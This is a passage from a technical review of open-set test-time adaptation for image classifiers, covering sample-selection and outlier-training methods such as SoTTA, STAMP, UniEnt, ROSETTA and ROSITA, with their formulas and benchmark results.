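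Both methods limit only false rejections. Limiting the share of outliers that get through requires labelled outliers that resemble future ones, and nobody can collect examples of every object that might appear on a road. Unlabelled scores can't replace these examples. A stream whose scores peak at 0.9 and 0.5 could contain trucks and flamingos, or it could contain only trucks, some in clear weather and some in fog, with identical scores. A threshold that correctly separates the trucks from the flamingos would also reject every truck in fog.

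## Can safer sample selection keep outliers out of the update?

Any single threshold on overlapping scores lets some outliers through, so several methods add safeguards. Some check more than the score before using an image to update the model, and others limit how much a bad image can change it. The four methods below differ most in whether they judge an image with the original model, the adapting model, or some combination of the two. Their papers all measure accuracy on known-class samples without penalising false rejections, and this section uses "accuracy" in that sense.

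### A balanced memory and a flatter loss

Gong and colleagues built SoTTA on two observations. Models are usually less confident about outliers, and they tend to give outliers the same few labels. For example, a model might call nearly every frame of random noise a frog. SoTTA keeps a memory of 64 images and trains only on those. For each new image, it

1. computes the softmax confidence with the current model, and discards the image unless this exceeds a threshold (0.99 for CIFAR-10-C, 0.66 for CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 for ImageNet-C);
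2. finds the predicted class that takes up the most places in the memory, if the memory is full;
3. replaces a random image of that class with the new one.

After every 64 test samples, SoTTA updates the model on the samples in its memory. The normalisation statistics also come from the memory, as a moving average that gives the newest values a weight of 0.2. Outliers that never enter the memory therefore can't distort these statistics, as they would if the model computed them from each incoming batch.

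Balancing the classes limits how much of the memory one kind of outlier can fill. With ten classes, each gets about six of the 64 places. If the model classifies every noise frame as a frog, noise fills about a tenth of the memory even when it makes up half of the stream. But an image leaves the memory only when its class is the largest. If no motorcycles appear on the road, a few outliers classified as motorcycles could stay in the memory indefinitely, and SoTTA would train on them at every update.

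The update itself has two steps. Let E(θ) be the average entropy of the images in memory, g its gradient at the current parameters θ, and η the step size:

ε = ρ g / ‖g‖

θ ← θ − η ∇E(θ + ε)

The first step finds the parameters at a distance of ρ = 0.05 where the entropy is roughly highest. The second computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original parameters. This approximately minimises the highest entropy within that distance, which to first order is E(θ) + ρ‖g‖. The update therefore favours parameters where the entropy is low and changes little nearby.

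Flatness helps because an outlier does damage by moving parameters that all images share. If it moves them by a small amount δ, the entropy on the remembered images changes by about g·δ, which is at most ‖g‖‖δ‖. A smaller slope ‖g‖ therefore limits how much the same movement can affect those predictions. This protection holds only for small movements, though, and many of them can add up to far more than 0.05. It also concerns entropy, which doesn't distinguish correct confident predictions from wrong ones.

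When Gong and colleagues repeated their random-noise test with the flatter loss, the gradients from the noise stayed high instead of dropping, evidently because the model was not fitting the noise. Accuracy on known classes also improved.

They also tested the parts of SoTTA separately. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, with as many outliers as known-class samples in each noisy stream.

| Parts used | No outliers | Everyday objects | Digits | Random noise |
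|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Confidence threshold only | 34.9 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 16.8 |
| Threshold and balance | 69.8 | 61.7 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| Flat loss only | 82.6 | 77.9 | 72.8 | 60.5 |
| Flat loss and balance | 82.2 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 77.7 |
| All three (SoTTA) | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

SoTTA reached 80.0% with random noise, 6.4 points above the best competing method. With images that an attacker had altered, it reached 84.5%, higher than on the clean stream. This may be because the noisy streams are twice as long, so SoTTA makes twice as many updates on them.

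Used alone, the confidence threshold leaves the model far below the frozen one even without outliers, perhaps because the memory fills up with a few easy classes. The flat loss contributes the most overall, but against random noise it needs the balanced memory, which adds 17 points. Adding the threshold to these two gains only two or three more points when the outliers are noise or everyday objects, but almost six when they are digits.

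SoTTA does much worse in some later tests. On ImageNet-C without outliers, Gong and colleagues report 39.8% accuracy, while Li and Shelhamer got 6.78%, against 18.2% for the frozen model. Lee, Lee and Lee mixed in corrupted pictures of places and got 2.66%, while their stronger frozen model reached 28.22%. Both retests ran through all 15 corruptions without resetting the model between them, which probably explains much of the low accuracy. If so, the flat loss slows the build-up of errors but doesn't stop it.

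### Checking the label and weighting the sample

*STAMP* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) also trains on a class-balanced memory of 64 images, but it checks each label against the original model. It averages the current model's predictions over 16 altered copies of an image, such as crops and mirror images. It stores the image if the average has low enough entropy and the same top class as the original model's prediction. When the memory is full, it drops an image from the class that has appeared most in recent updates.

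STAMP then minimises a weighted entropy, where Hᵢ is the entropy of image i:

L = Σᵢ wᵢHᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ, with wᵢ = exp(−Hᵢ)

Confident images get higher weights. The weights also depend on the parameters, and STAMP includes this dependence when it computes the gradient. The quotient rule gives

∂L/∂Hᵢ = (wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ)(1 + L − Hᵢ)

This is negative for any image whose entropy exceeds the weighted average L by more than 1. If L is 0.5, for example, the update lowers an entropy of 0.3 but raises an entropy of 2. STAMP therefore not only down-weights its most uncertain images but also makes the model less sure of them, which should help if they are outliers. Yu and colleagues found that this worked better than treating the weights as constants in the gradient.

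The method also uses SoTTA's two-step update, with a step size that shrinks towards zero over 150 batches on the CIFAR datasets and 750 on ImageNet-C. After that, the formula would raise the step size again, so an operator would need to know roughly how long each set of conditions will last.

Yu and colleagues tested STAMP on streams with 20% outliers. Each cell lists accuracy, then AUROC. The CIFAR results are averaged over four outlier datasets, and the ImageNet-C results use pictures of places as the outliers.

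| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 57.3 / 66.3 | 35.8 / 52.0 | 18.2 / 61.6 |
| EATA | 77.5 / 74.1 | 57.7 / 77.4 | 46.4 / 72.6 |
| SoTTA | 79.1 / 68.8 | 54.1 / 65.7 | 41.7 / 67.8 |
| STAMP | 81.6 / 80.9 | 62.3 / 84.7 | 46.4 / 77.7 |

On ImageNet-C, STAMP is no more accurate than EATA, which wasn't designed for outliers. STAMP's only advantage is a higher AUROC, and some of that may come from averaging over 16 copies, which improves outlier detection whatever the model trains on.

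An ablation on CIFAR-100-C, with corrupted house numbers as outliers, tested the memory and the weights separately. With only the flat loss and the shrinking step size, accuracy was 59.2% and AUROC 70.8%. Adding the weights left accuracy at 59.3% but raised AUROC to 77.7%. Adding the memory instead gave 61.5% and 75.1%, and adding both gave 63.7% and 82.1%. Most of the gain in accuracy on known classes therefore came from the memory, while the weights mainly improved outlier detection.

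The filter that decides which samples enter STAMP's memory is looser than it sounds. Yu and colleagues set the entropy threshold at 0.25 of the maximum for CIFAR-10-C, but at 0.9 for CIFAR-100-C and 0.8 for ImageNet-C. By the arithmetic used earlier for EATA's rule, the last two thresholds would accept predictions split evenly over 63 and 251 classes, respectively. On ImageNet-C, they also dropped the comparison with the original model because it rejected too many images. STAMP probably filters out very little there, so its ImageNet-C results are weak evidence about the value of strict selection.

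Lee, Lee and Lee retested STAMP with equal numbers of known-class samples and outliers and no resets, and the results varied with the type of outlier. On CIFAR-100-C, STAMP's AUROC was 92.61% when the outliers were house numbers but 39.79% when they were textures, compared with 62.37% for the frozen model on textures. However, they scored every method by energy, whereas STAMP was designed to use entropy. STAMP also took 0.626 seconds per batch in their tests, about 26 times as long as Tent.

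### Comparing the adapted model with the original

SoTTA trusts the current model's confidence, which training on outliers can inflate. The rule that Lee, Das and colleagues proposed in 2023 asks instead how confidence has changed. If c is the class that the original model predicts for an image, the image may train the model only if

p_adapted(c) ≥ p_original(c)

The update minimises the entropy of the model's predictions on the accepted images. A second term keeps the average prediction of the batch spread over the classes, so that the model doesn't assign every image to the same class.

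This can work because an image's confidence depends on updates from many other images. Suppose the original model calls a foggy truck a car. Entropy minimisation on that image raises its probability of being a car. But if most trucks get the right label, their updates raise the probability of "truck" for anything that looks like one, including this image, and its probability of being a car falls. Lee, Das and colleagues call this the wisdom of crowds. They found that the gradients of correctly classified images were more similar to one another than to those of images wrongly given the same label. After 50 rounds of Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the change in confidence separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 89.42%, compared with 58.29% for confidence alone.

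The argument is weaker for outliers. No crowd of correctly labelled flamingos exists to pull a flamingo away from "truck", so its confidence falls only if the updates from known classes happen to push it down. The rule should also tell little in these cases:

- Just after adaptation starts, the two models are nearly identical, so the comparison has almost nothing to measure.
- If many similar outliers get the same label, they form a crowd of their own and raise one another's confidence. A leaf stuck to the lens would do this.
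- If most predictions in some class are wrong from the start, the majority supports the error.

With house numbers as the outliers, the change in confidence had an AUROC of 83.50% on CIFAR-10-C, while energy had 56.26%. Both figures come from a Tent model that had adapted to outliers for 50 rounds, so energy was unlikely to do well. They also exclude known-class images that the model misclassified, which makes the task easier.

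The rule's clearest benefit is that it prevents collapse. These error rates are for known classes, averaged over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C, with outliers making up half of each batch. One round is all 15 corruptions.

| Method | After 1 round | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 47.24 | 47.24 |
| Updated statistics only | 40.47 | 40.47 |
| Tent | 51.33 | 89.87 |
| Tent with the rule | 39.29 | 40.49 |

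On noisy streams, the rule cuts Tent's error by more than half after 50 rounds, but the result is no better than updating the statistics without taking any gradient steps. Even after one round, the gradient steps gain only about a point.

The rule also isn't enough for every method. SWR, which updates all of the model's parameters, reached 90.55% error on the noisy CIFAR-10-C stream after 50 rounds. Adding the rule reduced this to 72.58%, still about four times the frozen model's 18.27%.

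An ablation shows that the comparison has to use probabilities. When Lee, Das and colleagues used logits instead in *Supplementary for Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds*, the error after 50 rounds without outliers rose from 14.10% to 33.46% on CIFAR-10-C and from 38.62% to 72.08% on CIFAR-100-C. Tent without any filter had an error of 42.34% on CIFAR-100-C. Logits tend to grow for all images as the model adapts, whether its predictions are right or wrong, so nearly every image passes the filter. Probabilities have to add up to one, which makes the comparison more selective.

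The supplement also contains a useful test on road scenes, where the model labels each pixel. The measure is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes and three datasets. Tent scored 37.34%. Removing every pixel of an unknown class from its updates, using the true labels, raised this to 38.94%, but the confidence rule reached 40.24%. A perfect outlier filter therefore did less good than an imperfect filter that also removes wrong predictions on known classes. (For these scenes Lee, Das and colleagues relaxed the rule, and accepted pixels whose confidence had fallen by up to 0.2.)

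The rule filtered outliers poorly when Li and Shelhamer tested it on CIFAR-10-C mixed with house numbers. It rejected 52.61% of the outliers, and accepted and correctly classified 51.98% of the known-class images. Even if it also accepted every known-class image that the model misclassified, more than 40% of the accepted images would be outliers. They restored the model before each corruption, which gave the two models little time to diverge, so the rule may do better on longer runs.

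### Two filters instead of one

In Lee, Lee and Lee's tests, neither the original model nor the adapting one filtered samples reliably on its own. The original model wrongly rejected more than half of the known-class samples. It has learned nothing about the new conditions, so a truck in fog remains unlike its training data however long the fog lasts. The adapting model learns about the fog but also learns from its own errors, and it filtered well for only about 300 batches, or three corruptions.

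The averaged model was more stable but slow to learn, because each update moves its parameters only 0.1% of the way towards those of the adapting model. At the end of a corruption that lasts 100 batches, the adapting model's parameters from those batches make up only 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of the average. During the first 300 batches, the averaged model filtered less accurately than the adapting model.

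Primary-auxiliary filtering scores each image by prediction entropy under both models and compares each score with the usual threshold, τ = 0.4 log C. The update depends on both results.

| Adapting model | Averaged model | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Below τ | Below τ | Lower the entropy, with a weight above 1 |
| Below τ | Above τ | Lower the entropy, with a weight below 1 |
| Above τ | Below τ | None |
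| Above τ | Above τ | Raise the entropy |

The weight is exp(τ − H), where H is the averaged model's entropy. With 100 classes τ is 1.84, so an image with H = 0.5 gets a weight of 3.8 and one with H = 3 gets 0.31. The third row breaks the feedback loop, because when only the adapting model has become unsure of foggy trucks, the method doesn't train it to be more unsure.

The method makes its final predictions by blending the logits of the original, adapting and averaged models, giving slightly more weight to the more confident ones. Each part of the method contributed as follows on CIFAR-100-C mixed with house numbers.

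| Version | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 53.25 | 60.55 |
| Tent, no filter | 20.76 | 67.69 |
| Adapting model as filter | 26.27 | 82.98 |
| Averaged model as filter | 55.83 | 97.11 |
| Both filters | 58.27 | 97.61 |
| Both filters and blended answers | 62.59 | 97.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from the averaged model. Using both filters adds 2.4 points of accuracy, and blending the answers adds another 4.3. Without blending, the method would be less accurate than the confidence-difference rule, which reached 60.24% on the same stream. The method's lead in accuracy therefore depends on blending as much as on sample selection, but it leads in AUROC even without blending.

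On ImageNet-C with Places as the outliers, the full method reached 48.22% accuracy and an AUROC of 84.18%, slightly ahead of STAMP's 46.88% and 80.11%. It was also much faster, at 0.083 seconds per batch. These comparisons come from the paper that introduced the method, but the test did cover all 15 corruptions without a reset, the condition under which SoTTA collapsed.

### Are confident samples safe?

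All four methods rely on confidence in some form, and a stricter threshold helps only if it removes a larger share of the accepted outliers than of the accepted known-class samples. Suppose 5% of outliers look so much like known classes that their scores follow the same distribution, and the filter rejects all the others. Any threshold that accepts a share a of known-class samples then accepts 0.05a of outliers. Known-class samples make up about 95% of the accepted images on an even mix, and 69% when outliers are 90% of the stream. Raising the threshold improves neither figure and leaves fewer images to learn from.

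Yu and colleagues tested a similar case. They kept eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as known and used the other two as outliers, so both groups came from the same dataset and had the same corruptions. STAMP's AUROC was 69.4%, compared with an average of 80.9% when the outliers came from other datasets. With 80 known and 20 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, it was 71.2%, compared with 84.7%. STAMP still beat the other methods in both tests, but the scores of known-class samples and outliers overlap so much that any filter that kept most of the known-class samples would also let many outliers through.

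Primary-auxiliary filtering also detects outliers less well when they resemble the known classes. On CIFAR-100-C, its AUROC was 97.61% when the outliers were house numbers and 84.16% when they were Tiny-ImageNet pictures, which show everyday objects like those in the known classes.

SoTTA's largest drop on ImageNet-C also came from outliers of this type. Its accuracy was 39.8% on the clean stream and 39.0% with random noise, but 27.9% with CIFAR-100 images. SAR reached 27.6% with the same images, so SoTTA's extra safeguards brought little or no benefit there. However, some of these "outliers" may have had a correct label, because several CIFAR-100 classes, such as lion and lawn mower, are also ImageNet classes.

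Adaptation can also make a model confident about outliers that look nothing like the known classes. In Li and Shelhamer's tests on CIFAR-10-C, the frozen model had an AUROC of about 78% with either house numbers or CIFAR-100 images as the outliers. After adaptation with SoTTA, AUROC was still 77.65% with CIFAR-100 images but fell to 68.13% with house numbers. SoTTA also gave house numbers higher confidence than Tent did, even though Tent trains on every sample. A high-confidence memory can evidently reinforce the errors that get into it.

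Yet SoTTA's accuracy on known classes fell only slightly, from 87.68% without outliers to 86.87% with CIFAR-100 images and 86.26% with house numbers. So confident outliers can be fairly safe for a system that only needs to classify known objects, such as trucks, but still harmful for one that also needs to reject unknown objects, such as flamingos.

### What strict selection throws away

Hard images are often the most useful ones for a model to learn from, but a strict filter can discard them. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Phuong, Minh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one such filter, DeYO, discards on streams without outliers. DeYO accepts an image only if the model's prediction is confident (low-entropy) and becomes less confident when the image's patches are shuffled. On ImageNet-C, it trained on about 14% of the images, although 25% to 30% had low entropy. Even with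 this filtering, only 60% to 70% of the labels it trained on were correct across four datasets.

Average accuracy can still drop only slightly. On clean CIFAR-10-C, training with the flat loss gave 82.6% accuracy when every sample was used and 82.2% with SoTTA's memory. Adding the confidence-difference rule to Tent for one clean round changed the error from 12.56% to 12.39% on CIFAR-10-C and from 36.04% to 36.18% on CIFAR-100-C. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet-C, the rule cut the error from 68.53% to 59.90%, because many of the images it discarded had wrong labels. STAMP had the highest accuracy on clean streams of the methods Yu and colleagues tested, with 84.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 64.4% on CIFAR-100-C.

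A method can lose accuracy on particular conditions without the loss being visible in its average. On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, where the frozen model's accuracy was only 33.9%, SoTTA reached 83.9% on the clean stream, compared with 86.9% from updating the statistics alone. A threshold of 0.99 probably admits few such images at first, and SoTTA's statistics also change slowly. Niu, Chen and colleagues warn in their survey about this situation, in which a filter discards useful hard samples because the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

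One remedy is to reconsider rejected images after the model has been updated. *POEM* (Yi, Deng and colleagues, 2025) updates the model on the confident part of a batch, rescores the whole batch, and trains on whatever now passes. It repeats this for a set number of rounds or until the selection stops changing. On ImageNet-C, only a small number of images moved from rejected to accepted, but the model was very confident about them afterwards. Yi and colleagues developed this method for streams without outliers. On a noisy stream, an update that makes the model more confident about a foggy truck can also make it more confident about an outlier, such as a flamingo, so rescoring could let both in.

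## Can rejected samples be used for training instead of discarded?

Many of the methods above learn nothing from the images they reject. If the filter is right, though, those images are examples of the outliers in this particular stream, and similar ones may follow. A leaf stuck to the lens will probably still be there in the next hundred frames. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *DM-POSA* (2025), argue that throwing such images away wastes information that could help a model recognise difficult outliers. (They are a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who developed ROSETTA.)

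Training on rejected samples can backfire if the filter wrongly rejects a foggy car, because the model then learns to treat foggy cars as outliers. A simulation by Schlachter and colleagues suggests that this kind of error can be serious. On a stream without outliers, false "unknown" labels did far more harm than labels that named the wrong known class.

### Raising the entropy of rejected images

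The simplest way to train on a rejected image is to make the model less certain about it. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* does this with UniEnt, which sorts each batch with a Gaussian mixture and then minimises

L = mean H(accepted) − λ₁ · mean H(rejected) − λ₂ · H(p̄)

Here H is entropy and p̄ is the average prediction over the whole batch. Minimising L makes the model more confident about accepted images and less confident about rejected ones. The last term keeps the average prediction spread across the classes, as in the confidence-difference method.

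Raising entropy reverses the logit changes worked out earlier, so an outlier that already leaves the model completely unsure produces no push at all.

The loss averages each group separately, so each image counts for more when its group is small. Suppose a batch has 190 accepted and 10 rejected images, and λ₁ is 0.2. Each rejected image then has a weight of 0.02, almost four times that of an accepted one. On a stream with few outliers, a handful of wrongly rejected cars could have a large effect on the update.

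The main tests mixed corrupted CIFAR images with an equal number of corrupted house-number images, and ran through all 15 corruptions without resetting the model. Accuracy again ignores false rejections. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) combines classification with outlier detection. It is the area under a curve that plots, for every possible threshold, the share of known-class samples the model accepts and classifies correctly against the share of outliers it accepts. This area equals the probability that the model classifies a random known-class sample correctly and scores it above a random outlier, so OSCR can't exceed either accuracy or AUROC.

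Each cell lists accuracy, AUROC and OSCR. The UniEnt versions build on Tent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.73 / 77.89 / 68.44 | 53.25 / 60.55 / 39.87 |
| Tent, all images | 79.38 / 65.39 / 56.73 | 54.74 / 65.00 / 42.24 |
| UniEnt, accepted images only | 85.04 / 81.80 / 73.57 | 59.30 / 86.09 / 55.55 |
| UniEnt, accepted and rejected | 84.31 / 92.28 / 80.32 | 59.07 / 89.28 / 56.26 |
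| UniEnt+ | 84.03 / 93.18 / 80.62 | 58.58 / 91.39 / 56.36 |

All of the gain in accuracy comes from the version that ignores rejected images. Also training on them raises AUROC by 10.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.2 on CIFAR-100-C, but lowers accuracy by 0.7 and 0.2 points. UniEnt was also built on EATA and on the confidence-difference rule instead of Tent, and in all six comparisons AUROC and OSCR rose while accuracy fell by up to 2.4 points.

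A small weight on the rejected images seems to be enough. On CIFAR-100-C, raising that weight, λ₁, from 0.1 to 1 increased UniEnt's AUROC only from 89.11% to 89.95%. Raising λ₂, the weight on the term that spreads out the average prediction, by the same factor increased AUROC from 87.02% to 94.53%, while accuracy fell from 59.44% to 56.62%. So λ₂ affected outlier detection more than λ₁ did, even though its term doesn't use the filter's decisions.

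In UniEnt+, each image's entropy enters the loss with a coefficient that depends on r, the mixture's probability that the image belongs to a known class:

r − λ₁(1 − r)

Training lowers the entropy if this is positive and raises it if it is negative. The sign changes at r = λ₁/(1 + λ₁), which is one half only when λ₁ is 1. With λ₁ = 0.2, the setting behind the CIFAR-100-C results above, the sign changes at about r = 0.17. A foggy car with r = 0.3, which UniEnt would push towards uncertainty, therefore gets a weak push towards confidence, but unfortunately a flamingo with the same r gets that push too.

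### Widening the entropy gap

Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-Aware Optimization*, use a smooth rule for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In models that hadn't adapted, they found that outlier detection was better where the average entropy of outliers exceeded that of known-class samples by more. Their method, AEO, tries to widen this gap. It divides each entropy by its maximum, so that H runs from 0 to 1, and computes

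W = tanh(β(H − α))

L = −W · H

The weight W runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at H = α. With α = 0.8 and β = 4, an image with H = 0.3 has a weight of −0.96, and training lowers its entropy. At H = 0.75 the weight is −0.20, so training still lowers the entropy, but much more weakly. At H = 0.95 the weight is 0.54, and training raises the entropy. Images with H close to α, where a mistake is most likely, barely affect the update.

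This description assumes that the program treats W as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the program differentiates W too, the turning point in this example drops from 0.8 to about 0.53, and the method makes the model less sure of many more images. It is therefore worth checking how any reimplementation of AEO handles W.

AEO also trains its separate video and sound predictions to agree when a sample probably belongs to a known class and to disagree when it is probably an outlier. This disagreement should make the combined prediction less certain.

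Dong and colleagues tested AEO on clips of kitchen actions such as cutting and pouring, with a model trained in one kitchen and moved to another. Over six such moves, AEO's average AUROC was 85.58%, against 78.30% for UniEnt and 65.94% for the frozen model, while accuracy stayed between 49.9% and 51.0% for all three. Most of AEO's gain came from the entropy rule, which reached 84.91% without the agreement losses. On corrupted clips from 100 action classes, AEO's lead was smaller. Its AUROC was 82.22%, against 80.80% for READ, a method that concentrates on confident predictions, and its accuracy was slightly lower than READ's, at 63.88% against 64.52%.

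Longer training on the rejected samples again improved detection but reduced accuracy. When AEO made ten passes through a set of human, animal and cartoon videos instead of one, its FPR95 fell from 66.75% to 50.53% and its accuracy fell from 59.53% to 56.81%.

### Do the two entropy goals conflict?

*Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* argues that lowering entropy for some images and raising it for others works badly because filters make mistakes. Even the best entropy threshold put 24% to 40% of samples on the wrong side in the CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet-C streams. As a rough illustration, if every update had the same size and each wrong update canceled a right one, about half of the intended training would survive at a 24% error rate and only a fifth at 40%.

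The paper's other argument concerns how a model becomes more confident. Ignoring any bias term, the logit for class k is

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ · ‖a‖ · cos θₖ

where a is the image's feature vector, wₖ is the classifier's weight vector for the class, and θₖ is the angle between them. Adaptation leaves the weight vectors fixed. The model can therefore raise a logit by lengthening the feature vector or by turning it towards the class's weight vector. Zhao and colleagues argue that entropy minimisation mostly lengthens it.

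The difference matters for outliers. Suppose there are three classes whose weight vectors all have length 1.

| Image | Cosines with the three classes | Feature length | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy car | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Foggy car, lengthened | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 10 | 0.84 |
| Foggy car, turned | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Flamingo | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Flamingo, lengthened | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10 | 0.58 |

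Lengthening every feature vector makes the model more confident about both the flamingo and the car. Turning the car's features towards the car class benefits the car almost as much and need not change the flamingo's prediction.

Zhao and colleagues checked this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images mixed with images of house numbers. For all inputs, feature lengths were stable without adaptation and grew steadily under entropy minimisation. This confirms that the features get longer, but not that the extra length accounts for most of the added confidence. Longer features also don't necessarily make outliers harder to detect. If every feature vector doubled in length, ranking the images by their largest logit would give the same order. Detection would get worse if outlier features grew proportionally more than the others, which is plausible because entropy minimisation produces the largest gradients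 for moderately confident predictions.

### ROSETTA's replacement for entropy maximisation

ROSETTA still minimises entropy on accepted images and spreads out the average prediction, but it drops entropy maximisation and adds two other losses:

L_ang = mean over accepted images of [1 − cos(a, μ_c)]

L_norm = mean over rejected images of Σⱼ |aⱼ|

Here μ_c is a prototype for the predicted class c. It starts as the classifier's weight vector for that class, and after each batch it moves 0.5% of the way towards the average features of the accepted images in the class. The angular loss turns the feature vectors of accepted images towards their prototypes without rewarding longer vectors. The norm loss shrinks the feature vectors of rejected images, which brings their logits closer together.

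An ablation built on Tent gives the effect of each loss. The cells list accuracy, then AUROC.

| Losses | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimisation on accepted images | 85.04 / 81.80 | 59.30 / 86.09 |
| With the angular loss | 85.66 / 85.63 | 60.88 / 85.97 |
| With the angular and norm losses | 84.34 / 93.75 | 59.20 / 91.80 |

The norm loss lowers accuracy by 1.3 and 1.7 points, more than entropy maximisation did for UniEnt on the same streams. ROSETTA matches UniEnt's accuracy only because the angular loss raised it first. ROSETTA slightly improves the trade-off between classifying known classes and detecting outliers, but doesn't remove it.

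In the main comparison on Tent, ROSETTA beat UniEnt by at most 0.3 points in accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, and by 1.5 and 2.3 points in AUROC. When it used the confidence-difference rule instead, it was more accurate than UniEnt+ but detected outliers less well, with AUROCs of 96.12% and 93.06% against 97.38% and 95.42%. On ImageNet-C, it had the best AUROC of the Tent versions, but only 57.35%, and its FPR95 was 95.08%, about the same as a random score would get.

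The stronger evidence comes from video. Zhao and colleagues added their losses to AEO and tested it on four shifts between human, animal and cartoon clips. AUROC rose by about three points each time, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. They also adapted a road-scene model to bad weather, but the results barely improved on Tent's. The overlap between predicted and true regions was 69.24% compared with Tent's 69.17% in fog, and 57.41% compared with 57.16% in snow.

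ROSETTA did less well in a later test by Hu and colleagues, who reran it and UniEnt on the two CIFAR datasets with batches of 100 instead of 200. ROSETTA was slightly more accurate than UniEnt, but its average OSCR was lower, at 66.21% against 68.10%. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 85.06%, far below the original 93.75% and close to the ablation result without the norm loss. One possible explanation is that the norm penalty was too weak for the new set-up.

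### Giving outliers their own prototypes

Other methods train rejected images to sit apart from the known classes in feature space. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2023, with a pool of outlier prototypes that grows as the stream runs:

1. Score each image by its distance from the nearest prototype, counting both the class prototypes and the stored outlier prototypes.
2. Find a threshold for these scores with the variance rule.
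3. Add an image above the threshold to the pool, then rescore the rest, so that near-duplicates don't all enter.
4. Once the pool holds 100 prototypes, drop the oldest to make room.

The training loss pulls a known-class image towards its class prototype and pushes it away from the other classes. It pulls a suspected outlier towards its nearest outlier prototype and pushes it away from every class. To limit mistakes, the method uses only the half of each batch with scores furthest from the threshold.

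Li and colleagues report these AccH figures for CIFAR-10-C. Alignment means matching the overall distribution of accepted features to the one from training.

| Version | Random noise | House numbers | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model with detector | 81.4 | 71.5 | 61.7 |
| Class prototypes only | 76.1 | 72.7 | 62.0 |
| Class and outlier prototypes | 81.4 | 77.4 | 63.2 |
| Alignment only | 80.1 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
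| All of these | 91.6 | 86.4 | 79.0 |

Outlier prototypes helped with all three types of outlier, but with random noise they only brought the method back to the frozen model's performance. Alignment mattered more for the other two types, but it requires statistics from the training data, which an operator may not have.

The method can also hurt performance badly when outliers resemble the known classes. Sreenivas and Biswas tested a version of it on CLIP, processing one image at a time. With CIFAR-10-C as the known classes and handwritten digits as the outliers, it raised AccH from the frozen model's 75.57% to 83.27%. With CIFAR-100-C images as the outliers, AccH fell from 68.89% to 56.46%, probably because known-class images entered the pool. For example, if a foggy car becomes an outlier prototype, other foggy cars can then match it.

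### Training only on the clearest cases

ROSITA, Sreenivas and Biswas's own method, leaves out the doubtful images. The variance rule divides recent scores into accepted and rejected groups, and ROSITA also uses their means, μ_d and μ_u respectively. These two means and the threshold τ create four possible ranges for an image's score s.

| Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| s > μ_d | Reliable known-class sample, used for training |
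| τ ≤ s ≤ μ_d | Accepted, but not used for training |
| μ_u ≤ s < τ | Rejected, but not used for training |
| s < μ_u | Reliable outlier, used for training |

ROSITA stores the features of reliable samples in two banks. The known-class bank has room for five features per class and the outlier bank for 64. For each reliable image, it finds the five nearest features in each bank and minimises

ℓ = −(1/K) Σ(z⁺) log [exp(f·z⁺/T) / Σ(z⁻) exp(f·z⁻/T)]

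where f is the image's feature vector, T is a temperature and K is the number of positives. For an outlier, the positives z⁺ come from the outlier bank and the negatives z⁻ from the known-class bank. For a known-class sample the roles are swapped, and only neighbours with the same predicted class count as positives. The gradient moves f towards the positives and away from the negatives, most strongly from the most similar negatives. Known-class samples also get an ordinary pseudo-label loss on the image and an altered copy. All of this updates only the scales and shifts in CLIP's image encoder, so the class texts stay fixed.

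The ablation is the best evidence in this section for training on rejects. These are AccH figures with handwritten digits as the outliers.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.57 | 71.50 |
| Known-class losses only | 79.24 | 62.54 |
| Outlier loss only | 79.84 | 80.82 |
| All losses | 84.17 | 83.53 |

On ImageNet-R, training only on samples classified as known-class made the model worse than the frozen one, while training only on samples classified as outliers improved it by more than nine points. Sreenivas and Biswas attribute the drop to digit images mistaken for reliable known-class samples. The outlier loss can counteract this by moving digit images in general away from the known classes.

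Digits are easy to group, though, because they look alike. With CIFAR-10-C as the known classes, ROSITA improved on frozen CLIP by 8.6 points when the outliers were digits, 4.7 when they were house numbers, and 0.7 when they were CIFAR-100-C images.

Leaving out doubtful images helped when there were many classes. Compared with training on every image, it raised AccH from 44.05% to 48.53% on ImageNet-C and from 55.16% to 57.34% on CIFAR-100-C. With ten or twelve classes, using every image was slightly better.

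### Combining prototypes with entropy

Hu and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a method called UAPA. Its filter adds an uncertainty score to the distance from the class prototypes. With C classes, the uncertainty is

U = C / Σₖ [log(1 + exp(zₖ)) + 1]

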